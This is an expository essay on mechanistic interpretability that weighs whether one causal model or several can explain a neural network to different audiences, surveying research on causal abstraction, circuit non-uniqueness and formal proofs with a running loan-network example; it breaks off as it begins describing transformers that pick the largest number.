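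Researchers can let their purpose guide what they look for, but it doesn't determine what they will find. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the choice of parts as a hypothesis. It describes a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers set aside the neurons that individually responded to features of a task, and could still detect those features in the combined activity of the remaining neurons. Anyone who wanted single-neuron explanations, for whatever purpose, would have missed this. An auditor who wants one latent for addresses may likewise find that the network spreads the information over many.

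### Holism: explanation by a linked collection

Hochstein rejects the usual pluralist conclusion, which would be that the FitzHugh–Nagumo model explains the action potential to someone who wants general patterns and another model explains it to someone who wants a mechanism. He thinks neither model explains anything alone, and only a collection of models can achieve all five goals.

His reason is that the goals depend on one another. People value general patterns because patterns help them understand and predict, and they value mechanisms largely because mechanisms help them control things. A model that achieves one goal by giving up the others loses much of what made the goal worth achieving. Hochstein cites experiments in which people were less willing to count an unintelligible model as an explanation, even when they read that it made good predictions.

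Hochstein illustrates how models support each other with a virus that multiplies inside a bacterium and then bursts out. Biologists can predict when it will burst out by calculating the best time for it to reproduce, without considering the genes involved. Adding the genetic details would make the model's predictions worse. But biologists still need separate information about the genes, because a gene with several effects could keep the virus from evolving the best timing. Potochnik agrees that they need this information to use the model, but thinks the model explains the timing without it. Hochstein replies that the absence of genetic obstacles is part of why the virus bursts out when it does.

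The 98% summary of the loan network has the same weakness as the virus model. The summary works only for a particular mix of applicants, and it doesn't show this. On Hochstein's view, a regulator who has only the summary has no explanation and would also need an account of when the summary fails.

Hochstein accepts that a doctor may reasonably use whichever model helps to treat a patient, but he regards this as a practical priority that doesn't make the model more explanatory. For the four audiences, practical priorities matter more than which model counts as an explanation. An engineer who has fixed the fault has what she needed, whether or not her model qualifies. The useful part of holism is the requirement that models be linked, since the links show each audience when its own model stops working.

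Holism resembles the layered explanations described earlier, but it doesn't require a shared base. In *One mechanism, many models*, Hochstein (2015) says that a collection of models can even include some that contradict each other. On the single-model view, a contradiction can't be the final result, because exact simplifications of one network can't contradict each other. If two accounts conflict, at least one must be wrong or only approximate, and researchers can check the network to find out which.

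### Going back to the source

Defenders of the single-model view can accept all these trade-offs and reply that they affect only the simplifications, not the complete model. The engineer can still find the weight on c in the loan network, even though the regulator's version leaves it out. Each audience can make its own simplification from the complete model, so one audience's omissions don't limit what another can learn.

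Levins had no such source. Nobody could build his complete model, so biologists had to use simplified models and compare them. This difference is the best reason to think that conclusions about explanation in biology may not carry over to networks.

The reply works only if someone can derive the simplification an audience needs from the source. The auditor doesn't need to read the weights of a large network if researchers can use them to produce an accurate account of postcode's influence. Otherwise, the weights are little help to the auditor, even though they contain the answer.

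Some questions are also about more than one network. Hochstein points out that a detailed model of one neuron doesn't show whether other kinds of cell produce similar pulses. Similarly, a regulator couldn't learn from one network's weights, however well understood, whether lenders' networks generally use postcodes to decide borderline cases. The regulator would need to compare many networks in terms general enough to apply to them all.

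## Whether separate simplifications can be joined in one model

A network's weights contain every simplification of it, but few people can use the weights. The single-model view helps most people only if there is an intermediate model that keeps what several audiences need and drops the rest. The common refinement of two or more simpler models is the least detailed model that keeps every distinction found in any of them.

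### A joint model always exists

Every simplification is a function of the network's state, so two states that differ in any simplification also differ in the network. A common refinement, meaning a model that keeps every distinction the separate simplifications make, therefore always exists, though in the worst case it is the whole network. The two views can differ only on whether there is one small enough to use.

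In the loan example, the separate simplifications can be joined in one model. Suppose an engineer tracing a wrong decision tracks m, the number of income and debt requirements an applicant meets, and an auditor tracks c, the postcode flag. The engineer sorts the eight possible inputs into three groups, and the auditor sorts them into two. A model that keeps both m and c has 3 × 2 = 6 states.

| | No flag (c = 0) | Flag (c = 1) |
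|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | refuse | refuse |
| m = 1 | refuse | approve |
| m = 2 | approve | approve |

The rule "approve if any two of adequate income, low debt and the flag hold" describes all six states exactly. Neither account alone shows that the flag matters only when m is 1. The rule also shows that the flag counts as much as income. Someone reading the weights could easily miss this, because income adds 2 to the total and the flag adds only 1.

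A model that joins two accounts may need a distinction that neither account makes. Suppose the engineer had tracked only M, which is true when m is 2. M and c have four combinations, but these don't separate m = 0 from m = 1, which the network treats differently when an applicant has the flag. The joint model has to separate those two values, which brings it back to six states.

The same procedure works in general. We combine the distinctions, look for states that the joint model groups together even though the network treats them differently, split them, and repeat. The process always ends, because it eventually reaches the full network, but it may not end much sooner.

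### When nobody can follow the joint model

Suppose four audiences each track 10 yes-or-no variables inside a large network, and 10 is about as many as any of them can follow. The size of the joint model depends on how many variables the audiences share.

| Variables shared by all four | Variables only one audience tracks | Total in the joint model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 22 |
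| 0 | 4 × 10 = 40 | 40 |

If four accounts each have ten binary variables and share none of them, the joint model has 40 variables, more than any of the audiences can follow. It has 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion, compared with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for each separate account. It may also need extra variables to predict correctly, as the model with M and c did.

Each audience could still take its own 10 variables from the joint model. A program can easily handle all 40, and could also use them to answer questions that involve more than one account. For example, an engineer could check whether a planned repair would change anything the auditor relies on, which isn't possible with four separate models.

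A pluralist could accept such a store and still say that no single model is usable by every audience, since nobody reads the whole store. The disagreement would then be mostly about what "usable" means. How much this disagreement matters in practice depends on how much the variables overlap in real networks, which researchers would have to measure.

### Combining what two experts know

Researchers have also studied how to combine causal models from human experts. Friedenberg and Halpern (2020), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, cite a 2014 proof by Bradley, Dietrich and List that no method of combining such models can meet a certain set of requirements. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) avoids this problem by merging only compatible models, which can include models that agree on just some of their parts.

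Friedenberg and Halpern allow some disagreement between experts who have studied different things. In their example, a chemical reaction needs enough of two substances, A and B. Expert 1 studies the reaction and knows that it needs a total of 9 units when it is freezing, 5 when it is cool and 4 when it is hot. Expert 2 studies how B forms and knows that freezing adds 2 units of it, but thinks the reaction needs 5 units at any temperature.

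Their method takes the rule for each variable from the expert who considered more possible causes, provided that this rule can explain what the other expert saw. Expert 1 can explain expert 2's figure of 5, because it is correct in cool conditions. So the combined model uses expert 1's rule for the reaction and expert 2's rule for B. In freezing conditions, each expert alone can go wrong:

| Units of A, and of B before the effect of freezing | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Combined model |
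|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | no reaction (6, needs 9) | reaction (8, needs 5) | no reaction (8, needs 9) |
| 5 and 2 | no reaction (7, needs 9) | reaction (9, needs 5) | reaction (9, needs 9) |

If neither expert's rule can explain the other's observations, this method can't merge the two models. Researchers studying a neural network can at least run it to find out who is right. But the method assumes that the experts mean the same thing by the variables they share, and two accounts of a network may have no variables in common.

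### Accounts that divide a system along different lines

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) uses the name "constructive abstraction" for the usual form of causal abstraction, in which the groups of variables don't overlap, and gives an example that doesn't fit this form.

In a picture of 100 × 100 black or white pixels, one variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. Both counts include the upper-left quarter, so the variables can't be assigned separate groups of pixels. We also can't set the counts independently. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, the left half has at least 2,500 black pixels. Beckers and Halpern conclude that we can only intervene on the two counts together.

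They point out that a single count of the black pixels in the whole L-shaped region would avoid the problem but would no longer give either of the original numbers. We could instead count the black pixels in the upper-left, upper-right and lower-left quarters separately. These quarters don't overlap, and adding the upper-left count to each of the other two gives the original counts. But the three counts have about 15.6 billion possible combinations, compared with about 18.8 million for the original two, so joining the accounts this way means distinguishing more than 800 times as many states.

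John Wentworth discusses a harder case in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a forum post about Beckers and Halpern's paper. We can describe a fluid by listing either the position and momentum of every particle or the density of mass and momentum at every fixed place. Wentworth treats the two descriptions as equivalent, which seems right if each place is small enough to hold at most one particle and we don't care which particle is which.

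The two lists contain the same information, but their variables interact differently. Each place affects only the places next to it, while a particle may collide with any other particle, depending on their positions. The usual equations for fluids describe densities and flows in small regions of space. Each region has its own fixed set of places, so these equations can be a constructive abstraction of the list of places.

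The densities in the left and right halves of a box can't be a constructive abstraction of the list of particles in it. Suppose particles 1 and 2 are in the left half and particle 3 is in the right half. The density on the left depends on particles 1 and 2. If particle 2 crosses the middle, the density on the left depends only on particle 1, and the density on the right depends on particles 2 and 3. The group of particles that determines each density changes as the particles move, but constructive abstraction requires us to fix the groups in advance.

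Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from some technical exceptions, an abstraction that allows every intervention on the simpler model must be constructive. Wentworth offered the fluid as a likely counterexample, but later commented that the example "doesn't work" because the fluid equations don't satisfy even their looser definition of abstraction. The example therefore doesn't refute the conjecture, but it suggests that these definitions exclude one of the most successful simplifications in science.

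In the comment, Wentworth proposed a different counterexample. The detailed model shuffles a list of variables and records the new order in another variable, while the simpler model has the same list unshuffled. Every variable in the simpler model depends on the recorded order, so the variables can't be matched to separate groups in the detailed model. Wentworth was fairly confident that the counterexample worked but had not ruled out some other way of matching the two models.

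Language models may raise the same difficulty. An engineer might track what a model stores at the twelfth position in a text, while an auditor tracks what it stores about an applicant's address, wherever that appears. The twelfth position is like a fixed place in the fluid, and the address is like a particle.

One way to deal with this is to change the variables before grouping them. We could convert the list of particles into a list of places, then group the places into regions. Geiger and colleagues' version of causal abstraction for neural networks allows such changes. The conversion loses nothing that matters, so both descriptions can still belong to one model.

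A model that joins two simplifications may have to be very large. Suppose one person wants the densities in a fluid and another wants to follow a single grain of dust. The grain moves when individual particles hit it, so predicting its exact path would take nearly all the detail about the particles, not just the densities and the grain's position. To keep the joint model small, the second person would have to accept a prediction of how far the grain is likely to drift.

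Wentworth and Lorell (*Natural Latents*, 2025) ask when one person's variables can always be translated into another's. In their setup, Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two sets of observations but explain the observations with different hidden variables. They assume that each person's hidden variables account for everything that links the two sets. Alice is then guaranteed to be able to work out her variables from Bob's, whatever his are, only if she could also work hers out from either set of observations alone.

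The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is such a variable, because either of two separate regions of the gas is enough to determine it. Variables like this don't always exist, and the theorem is about predictions rather than interventions. Still, the theorem suggests looking at information that a network stores in several places to find links between two accounts.

### Keeping the models separate

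In *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025) prefer to keep separate models and link them. They regard every causal model as one subject's imperfect view and consider it an "ill-posed question" to ask for the one true causal description of a system. In their framework, two subjects can communicate if their models have a common simplification that handles interventions consistently, and each sees the other's knowledge only through that simplification. *Networks of Causal Abstractions* (D'Acunto, 2025) develops a similar approach for groups of agents with no shared global model.

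Linking the models this way would lose too much for the loan network. If the engineer's model contains m and the decision, and the auditor's contains c and the decision, the models share only the decision. The engineer and the auditor couldn't discover from it that the flag matters only when m is 1. Such linking makes sense for people who have no common source to consult, but an engineer and an auditor with access to the same network can build the finer model.

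### Different models for different inputs

An account of a network may also be right about some inputs and wrong about others. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) join simple causal models by using different ones for different inputs. They trained GPT-2 Small to do two tasks perfectly: adding three numbers from 1 to 10 (1,000 possible inputs) and working out whether a short logical expression is true (64 possible inputs).

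Each simple model for the addition task has one internal variable, such as the sum of the first two numbers. These models were tested with interchange interventions, which replace the variable's value on one input with its value on another. For example, if the network is adding 4 + 2 + 8 and the replacement value comes from 3 + 5 + 1, the first two numbers should contribute 8 instead of 6, so the answer should change from 14 to 16.

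In the first four layers, the network still held the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only their total remained. In the layers between, the causal model that starts by adding the first two numbers fitted better than those that start with another pair, but no informative model fitted every input.

Pîslar and colleagues therefore divided the inputs into groups. They chose a minimum level of faithfulness, measured by interchange intervention accuracy, and searched for the largest group of inputs on which any single model reached it. They then repeated the search on the remaining inputs. They assigned any input that no other model could explain to a trivial model, which goes straight from the inputs to the answer. This model is always perfectly faithful, but it gives no information about how the network computes the answer.

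This creates a trade-off between the faithfulness of a hypothesis and its strength, which they define as the share of inputs that don't need the trivial model. Anyone can get perfect faithfulness by explaining nothing. For the logic task, they report these results at layer 10:

| Faithfulness required | Strength of single models | Strength of combined models |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% or less | 75% for one combination, 88% for another |
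| 80% | 100% | 100% |

Out of 64 inputs, the single models could explain at most 32 with perfect faithfulness, while the two combinations could explain 48 and 56. In the addition task, tested at layer 7, combined models also explained more inputs than single models when the required faithfulness was between 90% and 100%. At 80%, combining models had no advantage in either task.

The result is formally one causal model, containing the variables of all the simple models and a rule that selects the right ones for each input. This favours the single-model view, since the joint model explains more than its parts do at the same level of faithfulness. But it also counts against the idea that the network follows one simple algorithm on every input, and pluralists would welcome that evidence. The joint model can't show whether one model would serve several audiences, because it divides up the inputs,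 not the purposes for which people need explanations.

The combined model also has to be faithful only for swaps between inputs in the same group. If the 48 inputs were split into groups of 32 and 16, there would be 32² + 16² = 1,280 ordered pairs within the groups, or 31% of all 4,096 pairs. A single model that covers 32 inputs already accounts for 25%. An auditor who swapped values between inputs from different groups would have no guarantee that the combined model was right.

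### From a collection of models to a better model

The groups that Pîslar and colleagues found are lists of inputs, which don't explain why a model works for one input and fails for another. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for the reason. They trained GPT-2 Small to work out whether "(p and q) or r" is true, where p, q and r are simple comparisons. One part of layer 7 seemed to hold the final answer, but swapping its value gave the predicted result only 78% of the time.

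The account worked mainly on inputs where "p and q" was false. The answer is then the same as r, so this part of the network could hold r and still appear to hold the answer. Li and colleagues added a variable for "p and q", repeated the analysis, and arrived at one model in which the network first works out "p and q" and then combines the result with r. They could also rule out a rival algorithm, "(p or r) and (q or r)", which always gives the same answers. The new model replaced the partial accounts and needed no rule for switching between them.

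The method was less successful with Llama-3.1-8B, a larger language model. Li and colleagues tried to isolate the information the model uses to name the language spoken in a city, but their account passed only 14.3% of the tests. It worked about 98% of the time within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones, but usually failed elsewhere. The method showed them where the account worked but did not give them a better one. They warn that it may work less well when several variables interact.

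Simple models can also operate together on the same input. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied how language models answer questions about lists. For example, a language model might read that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and then be asked what Tim loves. The usual explanation is that it works out that Tim is fourth on the list and retrieves the fourth drink or food. The paper found that it also uses two other mechanisms. One retrieves whatever is linked to Tim, and the other follows a direct pointer to "tea".

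To separate the effects of position, name and pointer, the researchers took internal values from a run that asked about Ann on a different list, where she came second and loved pie. When these values are inserted into the original run, the position leads to "jam", the name "Ann" to "ale", and the pointer to "pie". With 20 items on the list, position alone explained the model's behaviour well near the beginning and end, but only about 20% of it in the middle. They found the same mixture in nine language models.

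They then built one causal model that adds the three effects together. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its predictions for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.95 on average. The explanation based on position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all 20 items as equally likely. This is better evidence for the single-model view than the logic and addition tasks, because all three mechanisms can affect the same answer and the joint model is still small, with 44 adjustable numbers for a list of 20 items.

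The high score is for predicting averages over 150 swaps, though, so an auditor couldn't assume that the model would be as accurate about one applicant. The mixture also changed when the researchers put long stretches of filler text between the items. The name's effect weakened, and the position information became less precise. A joint model that fits short texts may therefore need different numbers for long ones.

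## Whether a network has one faithful simplification

Explanations of a network can differ because people want different things from them. A more basic problem is that one person might ask one question, apply one set of tests, and still find several explanations that disagree. An explanation is identifiable if only one candidate passes the accepted tests. Under the single-model view, several simplifications can be correct at different levels of detail. But if two simplifications answer the same question in the same terms and contradict each other, they can't both be parts of a single underlying model.

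### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such disagreements in networks small enough to search thoroughly. They define an explanation as an algorithm plus a mapping of where in the network each step happens. Two explanations conflict if they have the same goal and simplify the network by the same strategy, but give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. This definition deliberately excludes the differences pluralists usually have in mind, such as explaining different behaviours or choosing different levels of detail.

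Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, a and b, two layers of three neurons each, and one output. A network can build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for "a but not b" and for "b but not a" and accept either.

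One way to find out what the network does is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and kept the 85 that computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logical step by choosing which of its activations count as 0 and which as 1.

There is often more than one way to do this. In the loan network, for example, m can be 0, 1 or 2. It means "adequate income or low debt" if we draw the line between 0 and 1, and "adequate income and low debt" if we draw it between 1 and 2. An interpretation of a whole circuit counts only if the meanings of successive neurons fit together, but the 85 circuits still had 536 interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in all.

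The other strategy starts with an algorithm, looks for neurons that could carry out its steps, and scores each mapping between steps and neurons by interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tried only two of the 56 algorithms that a network of this one's depth could use. They found 159 mappings with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm, after discarding any that was a narrower version of another.

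The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. In further experiments with other logical functions, the researchers varied the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. The circuit figures are undercounts because the search skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

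A network that computes a single logical function may have spare neurons, which make alternative explanations easier to find. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per layer to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations for each function fell significantly as the number of functions rose from one to four, with no clear further change beyond four. Language models do an enormous number of tasks, so they may have less spare capacity for each one. But they are also far larger, and these experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

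The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two layers of 128 neurons followed by a few layers of three. They could search only the small final part, where they found 3,209 perfect circuits. Any circuit for the whole network has to pass through that part, so if the network has one perfect circuit, it has at least 3,209. But the part they searched was about the size of the XOR network, so this is weak evidence about what happens inside large layers.

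### Two routes to one output

Whether these explanations contradict each other depends on what they claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X to two internal variables, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If we set either variable to 0, the network still gives the right output through the other. So three circuits reproduce the output perfectly: one with only A, one with only B, and one with both.

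Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help here. It eliminates the circuit with both variables, the only one that describes the whole network. The other two remain tied, and no rule that treats A and B alike can choose between them.

More interventions help. Suppose X is 0 and we set A to 1. The network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both remains. If at least one candidate is exactly right, adding tests can only shrink the set of candidates that pass.

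Suppose X is the postcode flag in a lender's network. An engineer who has only the circuit through A will cut it and find that the flag still affects decisions. An auditor who has only the circuit through B can correctly report that the flag affects decisions, but will be wrong about how to stop it. Either route is enough for the flag to affect decisions, and the two circuits conflict only if someone claims that theirs is the only route. Someone who holds the single-model view can include both routes in one model.

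Some of the XOR explanations may fit together like this. Exact causal abstractions of one network can't contradict each other, but the XOR explanations passed weaker tests. The researchers checked circuits by removing everything else, which can't show what the removed parts normally do. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that an explanation must account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for ignoring the parts it leaves out. They don't report how many of their explanations would meet it. In a large network, researchers also may not know which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding them as an open problem.

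### When the matching is too flexible

Adding tests is not enough if researchers can match an algorithm's variables to a network's activations in any way they like. They usually rotate a layer's coordinates, choose some of the new coordinates to represent a variable, swap the values of those coordinates between inputs, and rotate the result back. But the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible conversion, however complicated.

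Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this freedom a network will pass the interchange test for any algorithm that solves its task. They make five assumptions:

1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to work out exactly what the input was.
3. For each layer and each possible output, some setting of the layer's activations produces that output.
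4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

If a layer still holds the whole input, a complicated enough conversion can calculate any variable from it, including variables that the network never uses. After a swap, the conversion back can produce activations that make the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The conversion then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

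The loan network doesn't satisfy the second assumption, because we can't tell from m = 1 which requirement an applicant meets. So no conversion can make the rival account, which adds debt to postcode, fit the network. But Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second assumption, if we ignore rounding.

They also trained such conversions on Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The models read sentences like "Ann and Joe went to the shop, and Joe gave a pie to", where the right continuation is "Ann". The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a flexible conversion, interchange accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

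In the largest model the researchers tested, which has 410 million weights, the most flexible conversion scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. When they allowed only linear conversions, the score rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

Restricting researchers to linear conversions therefore makes the test more informative. This is reasonable if the network stores the relevant concepts linearly, but there is strong evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways, and a linear search could miss those. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Even their linear conversions sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the conversions had partly learned the task themselves.

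Another safeguard is to test the conversion on unfamiliar cases. The flexible conversions worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were also new. An engineer who wants to predict a network's future behavior has good reason to reject an explanation that fails on new names.

Researchers can also run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish, describes this check on BERT, an older language model. Simple classifiers could identify positive film reviews from the activations in any layer much better than by guessing. But they did not do significantly better on any layer of BERT than on 100 copies with random weights.

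The theorem shows that a perfect interchange score is not enough evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm, but it doesn't follow that the network uses every algorithm that solves its task. An account that passes with a simple conversion, keeps working on new inputs and fails on random networks has much more support than one that needs an unlimited conversion.

### Different circuits for the same copying task

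Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers extract several and compare them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models by removing connections that made little difference to the output. The task was always to copy, so after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model should continue with D. For each model, the researchers used words from four bands, from rarer to more common, and a mixture of all four. They ran each extraction three times with new words, which gives 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

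| Model size (weights) | Overlap of circuits, same band | Overlap of circuits, different bands | Benefit elsewhere ÷ benefit at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 79.5% | 76.3% | 81% |
| 160 million | 58.9% | 55.7% | 93% |
| 410 million | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 47.8% | 46.5% | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 38.5% | 36.6% | 97% |

Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The last column concerns connections that appeared for only one of the five sets of words. Bayat Makou and colleagues added these to the connections common to all five sets and measured how much accuracy improved. If the added connections were specialised, they would help mainly with their own set of words, and the figure would be low.

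In the largest model, most of the differences between circuits seem to be accidents of extraction. Even two circuits for the same kind of words share well under half of their connections. The connections that appeared only for one set of words helped almost as much with the others, and about 90% of them appeared in only one of the three repeats. A difference between one circuit for rare words and one for common words is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them differently.

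The circuits also have a lot in common. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets of words were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. In those larger models, swapping internal values between runs with rarer and more common words changed the answer as predicted at least 94% of the time.

The connections common to all five sets include most of a known copying mechanism. Some attention heads, the units of an attention module, record which word came before each word. Other heads use this record to find the earlier occurrence of the sequence and copy what followed it.

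A result like this is convincing only if the tests could have found a real difference. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, one for copying from the text and one for answering from memory. In all six models they checked, their tests correctly found different circuits for the two rules.

The copying circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, while circuits for more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the others' connections. They didn't test whether the model treats words differently at particular positions in the text or inside a single component.

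### Circuits with almost nothing in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that differ as much as possible. They mainly studied GPT-2 on the task of identifying who received something. After finding one circuit, their method searches for another, with a penalty for reusing connections.

The method found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500. Each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, even with all other connections set to zero. They shared 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmark tasks, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by between 5% and 11%.

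Chen and colleagues conclude that such a task has no unique mechanism, and support this with a theorem. When two sets of connections overlap little but contribute almost equally to the model's score for each possible answer, both give the same answer as the full model if the discrepancies in the scores are small enough. For example, if the model's preferred answer leads by 3 points and no score changes by more than 1, that answer still leads by at least 1.

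The theorem assumes that two such sets exist. Chen and colleagues argue that such sets must exist because a large model has so many possible sets of connections that some will have nearly equal totals. That is plausible, but the circuits they found are better evidence for their conclusion.

Their data also contain evidence of a shared core. They extracted 20 circuits for the same task, each with about 930 connections, and 11 connections appeared in all 20. Twenty random sets of that size would almost never share even one connection. Those 11 connections alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time. Three of them, which form a single path from the input to the output, were enough 86.7% of the time.

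Removing these three connections from the circuits reduced their average accuracy to 52%, about the same as guessing. When the researchers excluded the connections from the start, their method found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

Chen and colleagues still deny that the core is essential. The full model stayed at least 99.8% accurate when they removed any one of the three connections, although removing any two reduced its accuracy to about 31%. They also split the task by the order of the names and found accurate circuits for each half that used none of the three connections. But splitting the task changes the behaviour to be explained. For the undivided task, the evidence favours a small shared core with many ways of adding to it.

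The number of alternatives also depends on how strict the test is. A circuit in these experiments only had to rank one name above another. With a different extraction method, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% when they only had to get the task right, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. This fits the example with A and B, where adding tests removed candidates.

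### More alternatives when a model is unsure

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied groups of neurons that can change an answer, rather than circuits that produce one. In one question, a model has to connect the Eiffel Tower to France, and France to its capital, Paris. Yavuz looked for 12 neurons that would make the model prefer "France" to "Paris" when their activations were copied from a simpler question with the answer "France".

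This worked for 28 of 32 questions across three small language models, while 12 random neurons never changed the answer. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

Such alternatives were more common when the right answer had only a small lead over the wrong one. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a small lead and 4 of the 13 with a larger one. This result is preliminary, because Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger leads after seeing some of the data, and the questions also differed in other ways.

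A likely explanation is that a smaller lead takes fewer neurons to overturn. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly add up. If each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.5, six are enough to overturn a lead of 2.8, so two separate groups can each do it. Overturning a lead of 4.2 takes nine, and any two groups of nine must overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases, so finding two separate groups is not evidence of two mechanisms.

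Yavuz also shows that a group of neurons can affect the answer without holding anything specific to the question. In a test on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%. Replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, so the neurons seem to provide something necessary for answering all the questions. Chen and colleagues also set whatever they removed to zero, so the circuits they found may contain connections like this.

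### What this means for the two views

These studies find many circuits for a single task, but neither the engineer nor the auditor has an obvious reason to prefer one of them. The pluralist view does not predict this kind of non-uniqueness. As with feature splitting, pluralists would need to show that different circuits are better for different purposes, and none of these studies tests that.

The single-model view is stronger if many circuits share a mechanism. A description of how the Pythia models copy a word doesn't depend on which of the 75 circuits someone extracted, so researchers could base explanations for several audiences on it. To find such a mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. But copying a word is a simple task, and a language model's judgement about a loan application might not have a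 shared mechanism that anyone can describe so briefly.

The results count against the common practice of extracting one circuit and presenting it as the mechanism. This is risky for an engineer, who may leave another route to the same behavior open. It is also risky for anyone who derives official statements from a circuit, as in *Explanation Multiplicity*, because a second extraction might support a different statement.

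Mechanistic realists, who hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, can reply that this concerns our evidence and not the network. Many candidates may pass the current tests even though only one is true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that its argument doesn't require giving up realism. But to recover the true algorithm, a realist needs evidence that singles it out, so identifiability is "the empirical precondition for realist claims". Realists could appeal to simplicity instead, but simplicity doesn't distinguish the route through A from the route through B, and Méloux and colleagues found that it didn't single out one explanation in their networks either.

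This seems to be the right answer to a realist who already claims to know the algorithm. It is weaker against the single-model view, which allows for a network to have several routes to the same output as long as one model includes them all.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a position between the two views. People's purposes determine which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Once people have settled these, which explanation does best is a matter of fact. If several do equally well, researchers should report all of them. For the network with two routes, they would report that either route is enough, so an engineer would know to cut both.

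## What a proof checker needs and what a human reader needs

Researchers usually test an explanation of a network on a sample of inputs, where several conflicting explanations can pass, whereas a proof covers every input. A proof checker will accept a proof of almost any length, provided that no step is missing. Human readers don't need every step, but few would read a million lines. These two audiences differ so much that they are a hard test for the view that one causal model can explain a network to everyone.

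### What a formal guarantee is

A formal guarantee about a network is a theorem about one particular set of weights. The theorems of Gross and colleagues have the form

average score over all inputs ≥ b.

The score can be any exactly defined measure of performance. They use accuracy and treat every input as equally likely, so b = 0.95 means the network is right on at least 95% of possible inputs.

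Suppose the lender's policy is to approve applicants with both adequate income and low debt. The loan network follows this policy on six of the eight inputs, so its accuracy is 75%. We can prove this by running the network on all eight, but the number of runs doubles with each yes-or-no input we add.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the network adds a and b to get m. If m is 2, the total is at least 4, so the network correctly approves. If m is 0, the total is at most 1, so it correctly refuses. Each case covers two inputs, so these two steps prove an accuracy of at least 50%. A third step, for m = 1 without the postcode flag, covers two more inputs and raises the bound to 75%. A proof with no steps gives a bound of 0%, which holds for any network.

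### Networks that pick the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, and training used less than 2.5% of that number. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of all sequences.

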